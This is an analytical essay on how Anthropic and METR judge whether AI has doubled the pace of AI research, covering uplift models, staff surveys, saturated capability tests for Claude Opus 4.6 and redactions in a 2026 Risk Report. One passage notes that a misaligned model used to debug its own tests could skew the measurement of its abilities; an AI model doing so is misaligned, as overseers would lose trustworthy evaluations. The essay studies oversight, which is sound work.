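The table lists the choices that move the result and how far Anthropic's current wording settles each one.

| Choice | Effect on the ratio | Does the policy settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier period to use | 2.2 or 1.4 in the invented index | Mostly: the fastest extended rate, but with no date for when AI became significant |
| How to treat a slowdown from other causes | AI must more than double the pace to make up for it | Yes |
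| Whose models to count | 1.9 for Anthropic, 1.4 for all developers (METR) | No |
| Whether to include unreleased models | About 1.7 without the latest ones, 1.9 with them (Mowshowitz) | Not explicitly, but the company may act on anything it observes or expects |
| Whether to allow for a leap | 1.9 without one, 1.63 to 1.69 with one (dprkay) | Partly |
| Where to put the break | 1.86 or 4.28 in April | No |

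The entry for leaps is "partly" because the policy requires the old rate to have lasted for three model generations but sets no minimum duration for the new one, so a single leap could count as a doubled pace. The condition that further acceleration must seem likely should screen out most leaps, but it relies on a forecast.

Anthropic could settle the open choices before seeing the data. It could specify that the calculation covers its own models, released or not, that it dates them by first internal use, and that the new rate must hold for six months after allowing for any leap. Two analysts with the same data would then get the same answer. That answer might still be wrong, since a slightly different and equally sensible procedure could put the ratio on the other side of 2, but Anthropic couldn't have chosen the procedure to get a particular result.

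The choices matter less as the pace increases. If the all-developer figure stayed at about three quarters of Anthropic's own, as 1.4 is of 1.9, it would reach 2 when Anthropic's reached about 2.7. Even the analysis that gave METR its lowest figure, 1.1, would show a doubling once the main estimate reached about 3.5, if the proportions held. Below 2.7 or so, reasonable people can disagree about whether the same scores show a doubling. Anthropic was in that range in November 2026. It based its determination on future models, Zinner reports, so it did not have to choose among the ways of measuring current ones.

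## How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company whose research pace has doubled could have sped up because of AI, new chips, more staff or a good idea. Under Anthropic's policy, the company has to work out which. Some analysts estimate how much AI helps researchers and calculate how much faster research should go as a result. Others start with an observed speed-up and look for its causes.

### Four times the output, less than twice the pace

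In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey that asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average suited to multiples) of about 4, in line with the median in the March poll of 130 research staff. Yet Anthropic estimated that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by less than 2. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes the card's description of the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling".

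Both statements can be true because, as Anthropic points out, promising ideas still need testing at scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team used to come up with 100 ideas a month and had enough chips to test them all. With AI it comes up with 400, but it can still test only 100. It can pick the most promising ones, so progress speeds up, but by much less than fourfold. Anthropic has run into human bottlenecks too. *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review now holds up work, and that staff produce far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

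It is harder to tell how much the fourfold gain speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of uplift, that power is about 0.19 (40^0.19 ≈ 2), and a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 30% faster. Kwa points out that Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

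### What an hour of AI help is worth

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought the staff probably weren't getting an uplift of 4 in the sense that matters for progress. He also thought an uplift of 40 would do far more than double the pace.

He calls uplift "serial labor acceleration" and defines it through a hypothetical trade. A company would give up all its AI tools, and in return its technical staff would think, write, code and hold meetings X times as fast, without tiring. The uplift is the X at which the company wouldn't care whether it made the trade.

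Uplift by Greenblatt's definition can differ a lot from how many times longer the same work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week. She spends 30 of them on core research that would have taken 45 hours without AI. In the other 10, she has AI build dashboards that would have taken 155 hours by hand but are worth only about 5 hours of her core work. Her week's output would have taken 200 hours without AI, which looks like an uplift of 5. By Greenblatt's definition the uplift is 1.25, because 50 hours of unassisted core work would have been worth as much to the company.

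Greenblatt considers quadrupling the number of researchers at a company much less useful than quadrupling everyone's speed, because the company has to coordinate the extra people and some work can't start until other work has finished.

His own guess for April was an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in it, but he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the uplift was 4, he would cut his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

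He also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even what it had asked. The company later gave the number of respondents and the gist of the question, and acknowledged that many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition.

### From uplift to the pace of progress

Greenblatt's model of research has two inputs, labor and the computing power available for experiments:

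research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labor alone makes research about 46% faster, and doubling compute alone makes it about 37% faster. An uplift of 4 multiplies research progress by a little over 2.1.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research on algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which he assumes AI doesn't speed up. If the research goes 2.1 times as fast, the overall pace is ⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times what it was. To double the overall pace, the research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

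This result depends heavily on the exponents, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. With 0.7, an uplift of 3.7 is enough to double the overall pace, so the staff survey, taken literally, would imply that Anthropic's pace has more than doubled. With 0.3, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 21, and the survey result implies progress only a third faster. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8. Anthropic's figure of 40 is above this range, though he allowed that Anthropic might have meant, more loosely, that the pace would double around the time staff started answering "40" to a vague question.

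### Kwa's calculation from lines of code

In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person, without using self-reports.

He divided research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumed that each took half of a researcher's time before AI, which was roughly the median answer from people he asked. Each activity therefore has an exponent of one half in the standard economic model he used. Coding output has risen eightfold, and he conservatively assumed that AI doesn't help with anything else, so the uplift is 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83.

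Greenblatt's formula for research turns an uplift of 2.83 into a speed-up of about 77% (2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77). Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa treats that uplift as the point where Anthropic's threshold would be met, but he leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Since the threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, Greenblatt's uplift of 5.3 is the better figure if his other assumptions hold.

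Kwa found that the uplift is about the same whether or not extra code is useful without more of the other work. If researchers can't easily substitute coding for other work, they put the time that AI saves into the other work and spend only 17% of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. If the two kinds of work substitute easily, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, AI makes them only 4.8 times as fast at it, and the uplift is 2.91.

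The agreement is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to this assumption when output has risen about 7.4-fold. Still, the eightfold rise is evidence that research doesn't need code and other work in fixed proportions. If it did, even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled the amount of code.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. If coding took one third of the time before AI, the uplift is exactly 2, and if it took two thirds, the uplift is 4, the same as in the staff survey. Kwa kept the share at one half for simplicity and noted that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

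The lines of code may not be equivalent either. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that a whole experiment depends on. When Kwa assumed a much smaller speed-up for the important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was routine.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial in early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without. With AI they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa took 1.83 as a central value, which he called sketchy, and divided the eightfold increase by it to get about 4.4. Combined with the uneven speed-ups, this gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, though AI was already writing most of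 the code at the start of that period and the newer models are not much wordier.

Then there is code that hardly anybody needs. People at METR have used AI to build a visualizer for the dependencies among a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Suppose such code is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. In the simple model, the uplift falls below 2 once it makes up about 56% of the total. That is a lot of clutter, but not an absurd amount when code costs almost nothing to produce. (The model already makes some allowance for this, because each extra line adds less than the one before.)

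Kwa also worried that people might code more because AI has made it more fun, whether or not it helps the research. But if AI speeds up everything other than coding by even 1.3 times, the uplift rises to 3.22. He thought the uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, and that 2.5 was a reasonable central estimate.

The table runs these estimates through Greenblatt's formula. The last column includes his allowance for larger training runs.

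| Case | Uplift | Research progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for April | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa: wordier code and uneven speed-ups | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.40 to 1.50 | 1.27 to 1.33 |
| Kwa: uneven speed-ups only | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.59 to 1.71 | 1.39 to 1.48 |
| Kwa: simplest version | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Kwa: AI also helps with other work | 3.22 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
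| Needed to double research progress | 3.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Staff survey, taken literally | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Needed to double overall progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Overall progress does not double in any of these cases, so on this model Anthropic's conclusion in April was right even if its figure of 40 was far too high. But the cases come closer to doubling than "well short" suggests.

Kwa says that his assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

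### Five times as fast before the threshold is met

Kwa also used his model to warn that AI may account for only part of a speed-up. Suppose that over two years Anthropic's computing power grows eightfold while uplift rises to 3.5. The extra compute multiplies the pace of research by 8^0.45, or about 2.5, and AI multiplies it by 2. Research would then go 5.1 times as fast as before, but AI would only just have doubled its pace, because the extra chips would have sped it up even without AI.

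The 5.1 figure is probably too high as a forecast of progress. Research compute also grew in the past, and Cotra explains that this growth, together with steady hiring, roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. Some of the additional compute would therefore go toward maintaining the old pace. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, the total pace can rise several-fold while a threshold on AI's contribution remains unmet.

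### Asking the people who made the advances

Interviewing the people who made the advances avoids most of this modeling. When Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's previous trend, the company identified the advances behind the gains and interviewed the people involved. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would help competitors. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

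Interviews are well suited to finding out who had an idea. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller, or of a different kind, than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. (Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people had overlooked.)

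They are much less suited to detecting help spread thinly over many tasks. Suppose a researcher has a good idea in November and uses AI to write the code for forty quick experiments, which takes a month instead of three. She can truthfully say that the idea was hers and that the AI offered no insight, but without AI the advance would have come two months later. People find it much harder to estimate from memory when an advance would have happened without AI than to say whose idea it was.

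Anthropic also argued that any acceleration in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the measured rise in the pace couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would do. Greenblatt thought the opposite followed, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. He is right about what to expect, but his objection matters less if the interviews were correct and the earlier models had contributed little.

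### METR's estimate of 80%

By the autumn METR had reached a very different conclusion about the current pace, tentatively estimating that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is compatible with the April interviews because they concerned advances that people had made with earlier models.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining employee surveys and data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. The case for crediting AI is harder to judge because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic had METR's reasons redacted.

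The model-based estimates offer a rough check. METR's central figures imply that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in October, while Kwa's simplest version gives 1.5 for the second quarter. Better AI models were released in between. These estimates come from quite different evidence, so it is mildly reassuring that they are close. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which looks too low.

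Cotra worked backward from METR's measurement to the uplift it implies. If AI has doubled the overall pace, she reasoned, research on algorithms must be going two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. If labor and compute matter about equally for that research, the uplift must be the square of that two- to threefold speed-up, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Her rough guess for the current uplift was therefore about 10.

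Anthropic staff informally report about 12, and Cotra remarked on how closely this matches her own estimate. The match is weaker support than it looks, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and informal reports have been too high before. Her calculation also can't show that AI caused the doubling, because it assumes so.

### A share of what?

A figure such as "80% of the acceleration" is ambiguous when causes multiply each other's effects, because no cause then has a unique share. Suppose AI alone would have doubled a company's pace, extra chips alone would also have doubled it, and together they quadrupled it from 1 to 4. Without the AI, the pace would fall back to 2, so AI seems responsible for two thirds of the increase. But it is equally correct to calculate AI's share as if it had arrived before the chips, in which case it would have raised the pace from 1 to 2,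 or one third of the increase.

Anthropic's policy avoids part of this problem by using the rate of progress without AI as the baseline. Analysts still have to convert METR's 80% into a rate without AI. If it means 80% of the added speed, then at twice the old pace AI has multiplied progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. If it means 80% on a multiplicative scale, the figure is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The difference is trivial now, but at five times the old pace the two readings would give about 2.8 and 3.6.

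The larger difficulty is determining what else would disappear if the AI were removed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments are a different use of chips. The argument fits one Anthropic researcher's report of being held back by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

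If AI multiplies labor by the same factor as the company multiplies experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the speed-up to labor and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. For a twofold acceleration, AI's own multiplier is then about 1.36 instead of 1.74.

Tadepalli infers this from what a sensible company would do, not from data on what Anthropic did. His main calculation also assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it. He thinks this is probably false, since chips for experiments must be bought or taken from training and serving customers. If the cost did rise, the company would add less compute and AI would account for more of the speed-up, but he estimates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

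There is also a reasonable case for crediting AI with the extra chips. If Anthropic added them only because AI had produced so many more ideas worth testing, then without AI it would have lacked both the ideas and the chips, and the 80% figure could be correct. The policy's wording allows either reading because it doesn't specify whether to estimate the rate without significant AI contributions using the chips the company has now or the chips it would have bought without those contributions. For predicting what happens next, it is better to separate the effects of AI and extra chips, because a company can run many more copies of an AI researcher only if it can get the chips.

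### What would narrow the range

Some of the missing facts are probably in Anthropic's records. A monthly history of the compute it used for experiments would test Tadepalli's argument directly. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, most of the 80% is still due to AI, but if it jumped in step with productivity, AI's direct share is probably closer to half. Kwa's estimate would improve a lot if Anthropic published how much time its researchers spent coding before and after they had AI, and a quality-adjusted measure of code.

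Better surveys would help too. Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from a representative sample, ideally with an outside party asking the questions. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers that was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's surveys. It asked separately about speed and about value to respondents, their teams or their leadership. Separating speed from value should help with the dashboard problem, although the answers are still guesses about a world without AI.

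Researchers can also estimate the speed-up from transcripts of AI agents' work. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. This method takes little effort and doesn't rely on memory, but it measures savings only on tasks people chose to give the AI, including tasks they might otherwise have skipped.

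The obvious way to measure the speed-up is to randomly assign some researchers to work without AI, but this has become hard to do because those who rely on AI most have the most to lose by taking part. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later version (METR, 2026), returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR warned that the true gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

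A company could instead give each new model to a random half of its teams some time before the others, say two months, and compare how much the two groups achieved. Nobody would have to go without AI, and a company that is cautious about new models might want to introduce them gradually anyway. Each comparison would measure only the gain over the previous model, so the company would have to multiply the gains together to get the total. If each of four models made teams 1.3 times as productive as the one before, the total gain would be about 2.9 times. Errors in the estimates would multiply too, and teams without the new model would still benefit from code written by teams that had it.

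Even with better estimates of uplift, the exponents would remain uncertain, and they account for most of the disagreement over whether a doubling takes an uplift of 4 or 20. An experiment could help estimate the exponents by varying compute while keeping the AI tools the same. Suppose Anthropic doubled the experiment compute of a random half of its teams for three months. With Greenblatt's central exponents, those teams should make about 37% more research progress than the others. The difference should be 62% with a labor exponent of 0.3, and only 23% with 0.7. The company would need many teams to distinguish these cases, since a single lucky idea can dominate a quarter's results. It would also have to measure progress in a common unit, such as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given score.

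## Whether task-based criteria are easier to apply

A company with a task-based threshold can ignore those exponents and only has to find out whether a model can do a specified job. Anthropic had a separate threshold of this kind from March 2025 to February 2026. It had to apply that threshold to Claude Opus 4.6, which was close enough to meeting it that the answer was unclear.

A model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic considered this very demanding, because a model that could do most of the researcher's short tasks would still fall short if it couldn't manage long projects reliably. A model that crossed the threshold needed a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining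 how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

### Tests that could only rule the threshold out

Anthropic designed its automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold. A model that fails at small research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The table gives the main results. (A kernel is a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip.)

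| Task | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 100-fold | 190-fold, or 427-fold with experimental software |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Train a four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 21 to 22 |
| Build software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
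| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |

The model fell short on the last two, but Anthropic judged that the tests as a group had become nearly useless for ruling the threshold out. Opus 4.5 had already scored just above the cutoff on the research projects. Yet Opus 4.6 narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold, solving about 21 of 45 software problems when the cutoff was 22.5, so the tests evidently weren't neatly ordered by difficulty.

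Another problem is that what a model can do depends partly on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and work in steps. In the kernel results, the 427-fold speedup came from an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. So the same model did roughly a day's work with one scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one. A scaffold that nobody has written yet could let the same model do more.

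Anthropic, under time pressure, also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests and analyze their results. Anthropic acknowledged that this could let a misaligned model influence the measurement of its own abilities, but found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6.

### Sixteen answers

Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

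Anthropic then contacted the five respondents who hadn't answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one; for example, a respondent might doubt that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

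That count was slightly wrong. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though the company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected to counting a missing answer as a negative one. After follow-up, the accurate result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one unknown.

Anthropic was reasonable to check whether people had understood the question, but it checked only the answers that implied higher risk. If three of the other eleven people had misunderstood it in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. People may also feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than in a survey. METR had no reason to think this happened here, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

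The answer options were also coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been 0 out of 16 whether all 16 people had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Those two estimates should lead to very different decisions about safeguards.

Respondents could also see what the survey was for. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described the answers as a main input to the decision. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that this framing could lead respondents to understate what the model could do.

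Sixteen people are also too few to show much about opinion across the company. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all answered "unlikely", the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who disagreed would run from zero to about 20%. With five of 16 disagreeing, as in the first round, it would run from 11% to 59%. The sample wasn't random, either. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users of Claude may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who have barely used a model can't easily judge its limits.

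Anthropic did not set in advance how many positive answers would be enough, but it broadly expected a model past the threshold to get many of them, across most or all of the company's research areas. By that standard, the model could have replaced junior researchers in two areas without crossing the threshold, even though the company would have had good reason to start replacing them there.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes". He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

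### The right answer on weak evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

METR concluded that the risk was very low largely because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

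METR recommended offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and describing how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

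None of this would have been expensive, but METR's review took time, even though Anthropic cooperated and requested no redactions. METR officially began on March 6 and published on May 8, three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold and announced a more capable model.

Anthropic had better evidence than the survey of 16 people. When it looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold required full automation, so regular failures of this kind are enough to show that a model hasn't reached it, regardless of the survey's results. Anthropic described this finding only briefly in its system card. Its case would have been much stronger if it had included a sample of the tasks and the failure rate.

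A task-based criterion is easy to apply while a model keeps failing at things a junior researcher can do, because a company can settle the question by listing the failures. It becomes hard to apply only when the failures are rare or might disappear with a better scaffold. Comments in the survey suggest that Opus 4.6 was approaching that stage. Several respondents thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and that it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in under a day with some help. But it lost track of large codebases and had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new.

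### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

METR doubts such surveys partly because of its early 2025 trial, in which open-source developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The tools have improved a lot since, so the trial is now mainly useful as evidence about people's judgment. Even that evidence is an imperfect fit here, because the developers were judging their own speed, not whether a model could replace a colleague.

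The developers in the trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did too, their answers of "unlikely" would be more reassuring than they look. The survey's wording pushed answers the other way, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The trial does support METR's more basic point that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps, even when they have just done the work.

The 16 respondents also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between jobs, but the respondents may well also have been measuring different things.

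### Harder tasks and wider error bars

METR's own tests were also running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's task length at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had few very long tasks, and for most of those it had guessed how long people would need rather than measuring it.

If task length doubles every four months, the difference between 5.3 and 66 hours is more than 14 months of progress. If a policy had set a threshold of 40 hours, no one could have told whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it. In August, METR was still warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

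Harder tests are possible, but they cost more with each generation of models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the $100,000 price of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024. A test built from month-long research tasks would cost far more.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also covered tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks that a computer can check, but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

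Progress on judgment tasks is harder to quantify. METR rated models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings don't measure how large the improvement is or how much further a model must go to do a researcher's job. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

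Test results may also be a poor guide to real work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the task length implied by benchmark scores was 33 times the length OpenAI measured on its own work, with 80% success required in both cases. The corresponding ratio for Google was 41.

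With a 33-fold gap, a model that appears able to do a month (160 hours) of expert work would manage only about five hours of real work. Naam's benchmark figures are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. Still, anyone who sets a threshold on a benchmark has to decide how far to discount the results.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) complicates the case for replacing pace thresholds with task-length thresholds. ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make every model's task length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If task length doubles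 every four months, that error would make the date of crossing a fixed threshold almost five months earlier or later.

In these data, the speed of improvement is easier to estimate than the level a model has reached, so someone could apply a threshold on how fast task length is growing with more confidence than one on task length itself. Anthropic's pace threshold would still be hard to apply, because it also requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration and a way to combine many capabilities.

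Even the growth rate can be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An apparent acceleration could mean only that models were moving through a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

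### What better tests and surveys would fix

Anthropic could have avoided most of what went wrong in February. It could have asked for percentages, used a neutral title, and followed up with everyone or no one. A larger survey was evidently feasible too, since Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their productivity in March.

Saturation is a more serious problem, but Anthropic made it worse by using its tests only as evidence that a model was below the threshold. A model that passed them just received a more subjective assessment. The company could have decided in advance to treat any model that passed as over the threshold, and to apply safeguards instead of relying on a survey, unless there was strong evidence that the model was below it.

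Such a policy produces false alarms, and Opus 4.6 would probably have been one. The added burden would have been small, because when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance wouldn't depend on difficult judgments about capability. It published a report for Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the model was below the threshold. Treating an uncertain case as a crossing is sensible when the safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder to accept if the safeguard were a long pause or protection against state-backed thieves.

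Some problems would remain even with perfect surveys and plenty of hard tests. METR's objection that partial automation could already speed up research dramatically is about where the threshold lies, so better measurement can't resolve it. The job also changes. If junior researchers start to spend their days supervising AI agents, a model must automate that supervision too, and the threshold rises with every improvement in the tools. A company could prevent this by defining the job as it was in a particular year, as OpenAI did when it compared its models' help with what researchers had in 2024.

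The word "could" is the hardest part to apply, because a model that can't do the job today may be able to do it with a scaffold that somebody builds next month. Like the pace threshold's question about progress without AI, this concerns a situation that doesn't exist, but a company can try to build the scaffold. It could give a team three months to do so, then assign the model the same projects as several new hires. Because the job is remote, supervisors could judge the written work and code without knowing who had produced them.

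The survey question had a deadline, so by early May 2026 Anthropic could have checked whether anyone had managed to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher, and compared the result with its staff's predictions. It could then have given more weight next time to the people who had judged well. There is no equivalent check on an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI, because nobody can observe that progress.

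Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview within weeks of the release of Opus 4.6, so a three-month trial of Opus 4.6 would have ended with a much stronger model already in use. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded, Anthropic could reasonably have assumed that Mythos Preview would too, but if it had failed, the company would have had to repeat the trial with Mythos Preview.

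## Anthropic's 2026 determination and what outsiders could check

Anyone could try Opus 4.6 after its release, and METR relied partly on public experience with the model when it judged the risk very low. Outsiders can check much less when a company reports how fast it is progressing, because most of the evidence is in internal records. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November, it declared its acceleration threshold met. METR saw a lot of the evidence in between, but could publish only part of it.

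### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Model 2 was the more capable of the two, so the public couldn't try the strongest model in the assessment.

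In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was relative to how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

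METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

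At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes two years of progress in a year and about six days. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the estimate had been 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because 2 is the number in Anthropic's policy. Suppose, with an invented margin of error, that the estimate was 1.97 and Anthropic was 95% sure that the true figure lay between 1.5 and 2.6. There would then be about a 46% chance that it was above 2. Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high might bring this down to 40%. Even at 40%, a reader would want to know. (Exceeding 2 on this indicator wouldn't have been enough to meet the threshold, which has other conditions.)

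The public learned of the 1.97 figure on November 5, twelve weeks after the Risk Report came out. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review but left that figure in, so it presumably could have published a similar one in August without revealing much.

When the Risk Report appeared, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised how much Anthropic had disclosed. He had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company was volunteering a lot of new information, some of it alarming. His praise assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Softening an estimate is much less serious than that, but it shows why outsiders want someone to read the private version.

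### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

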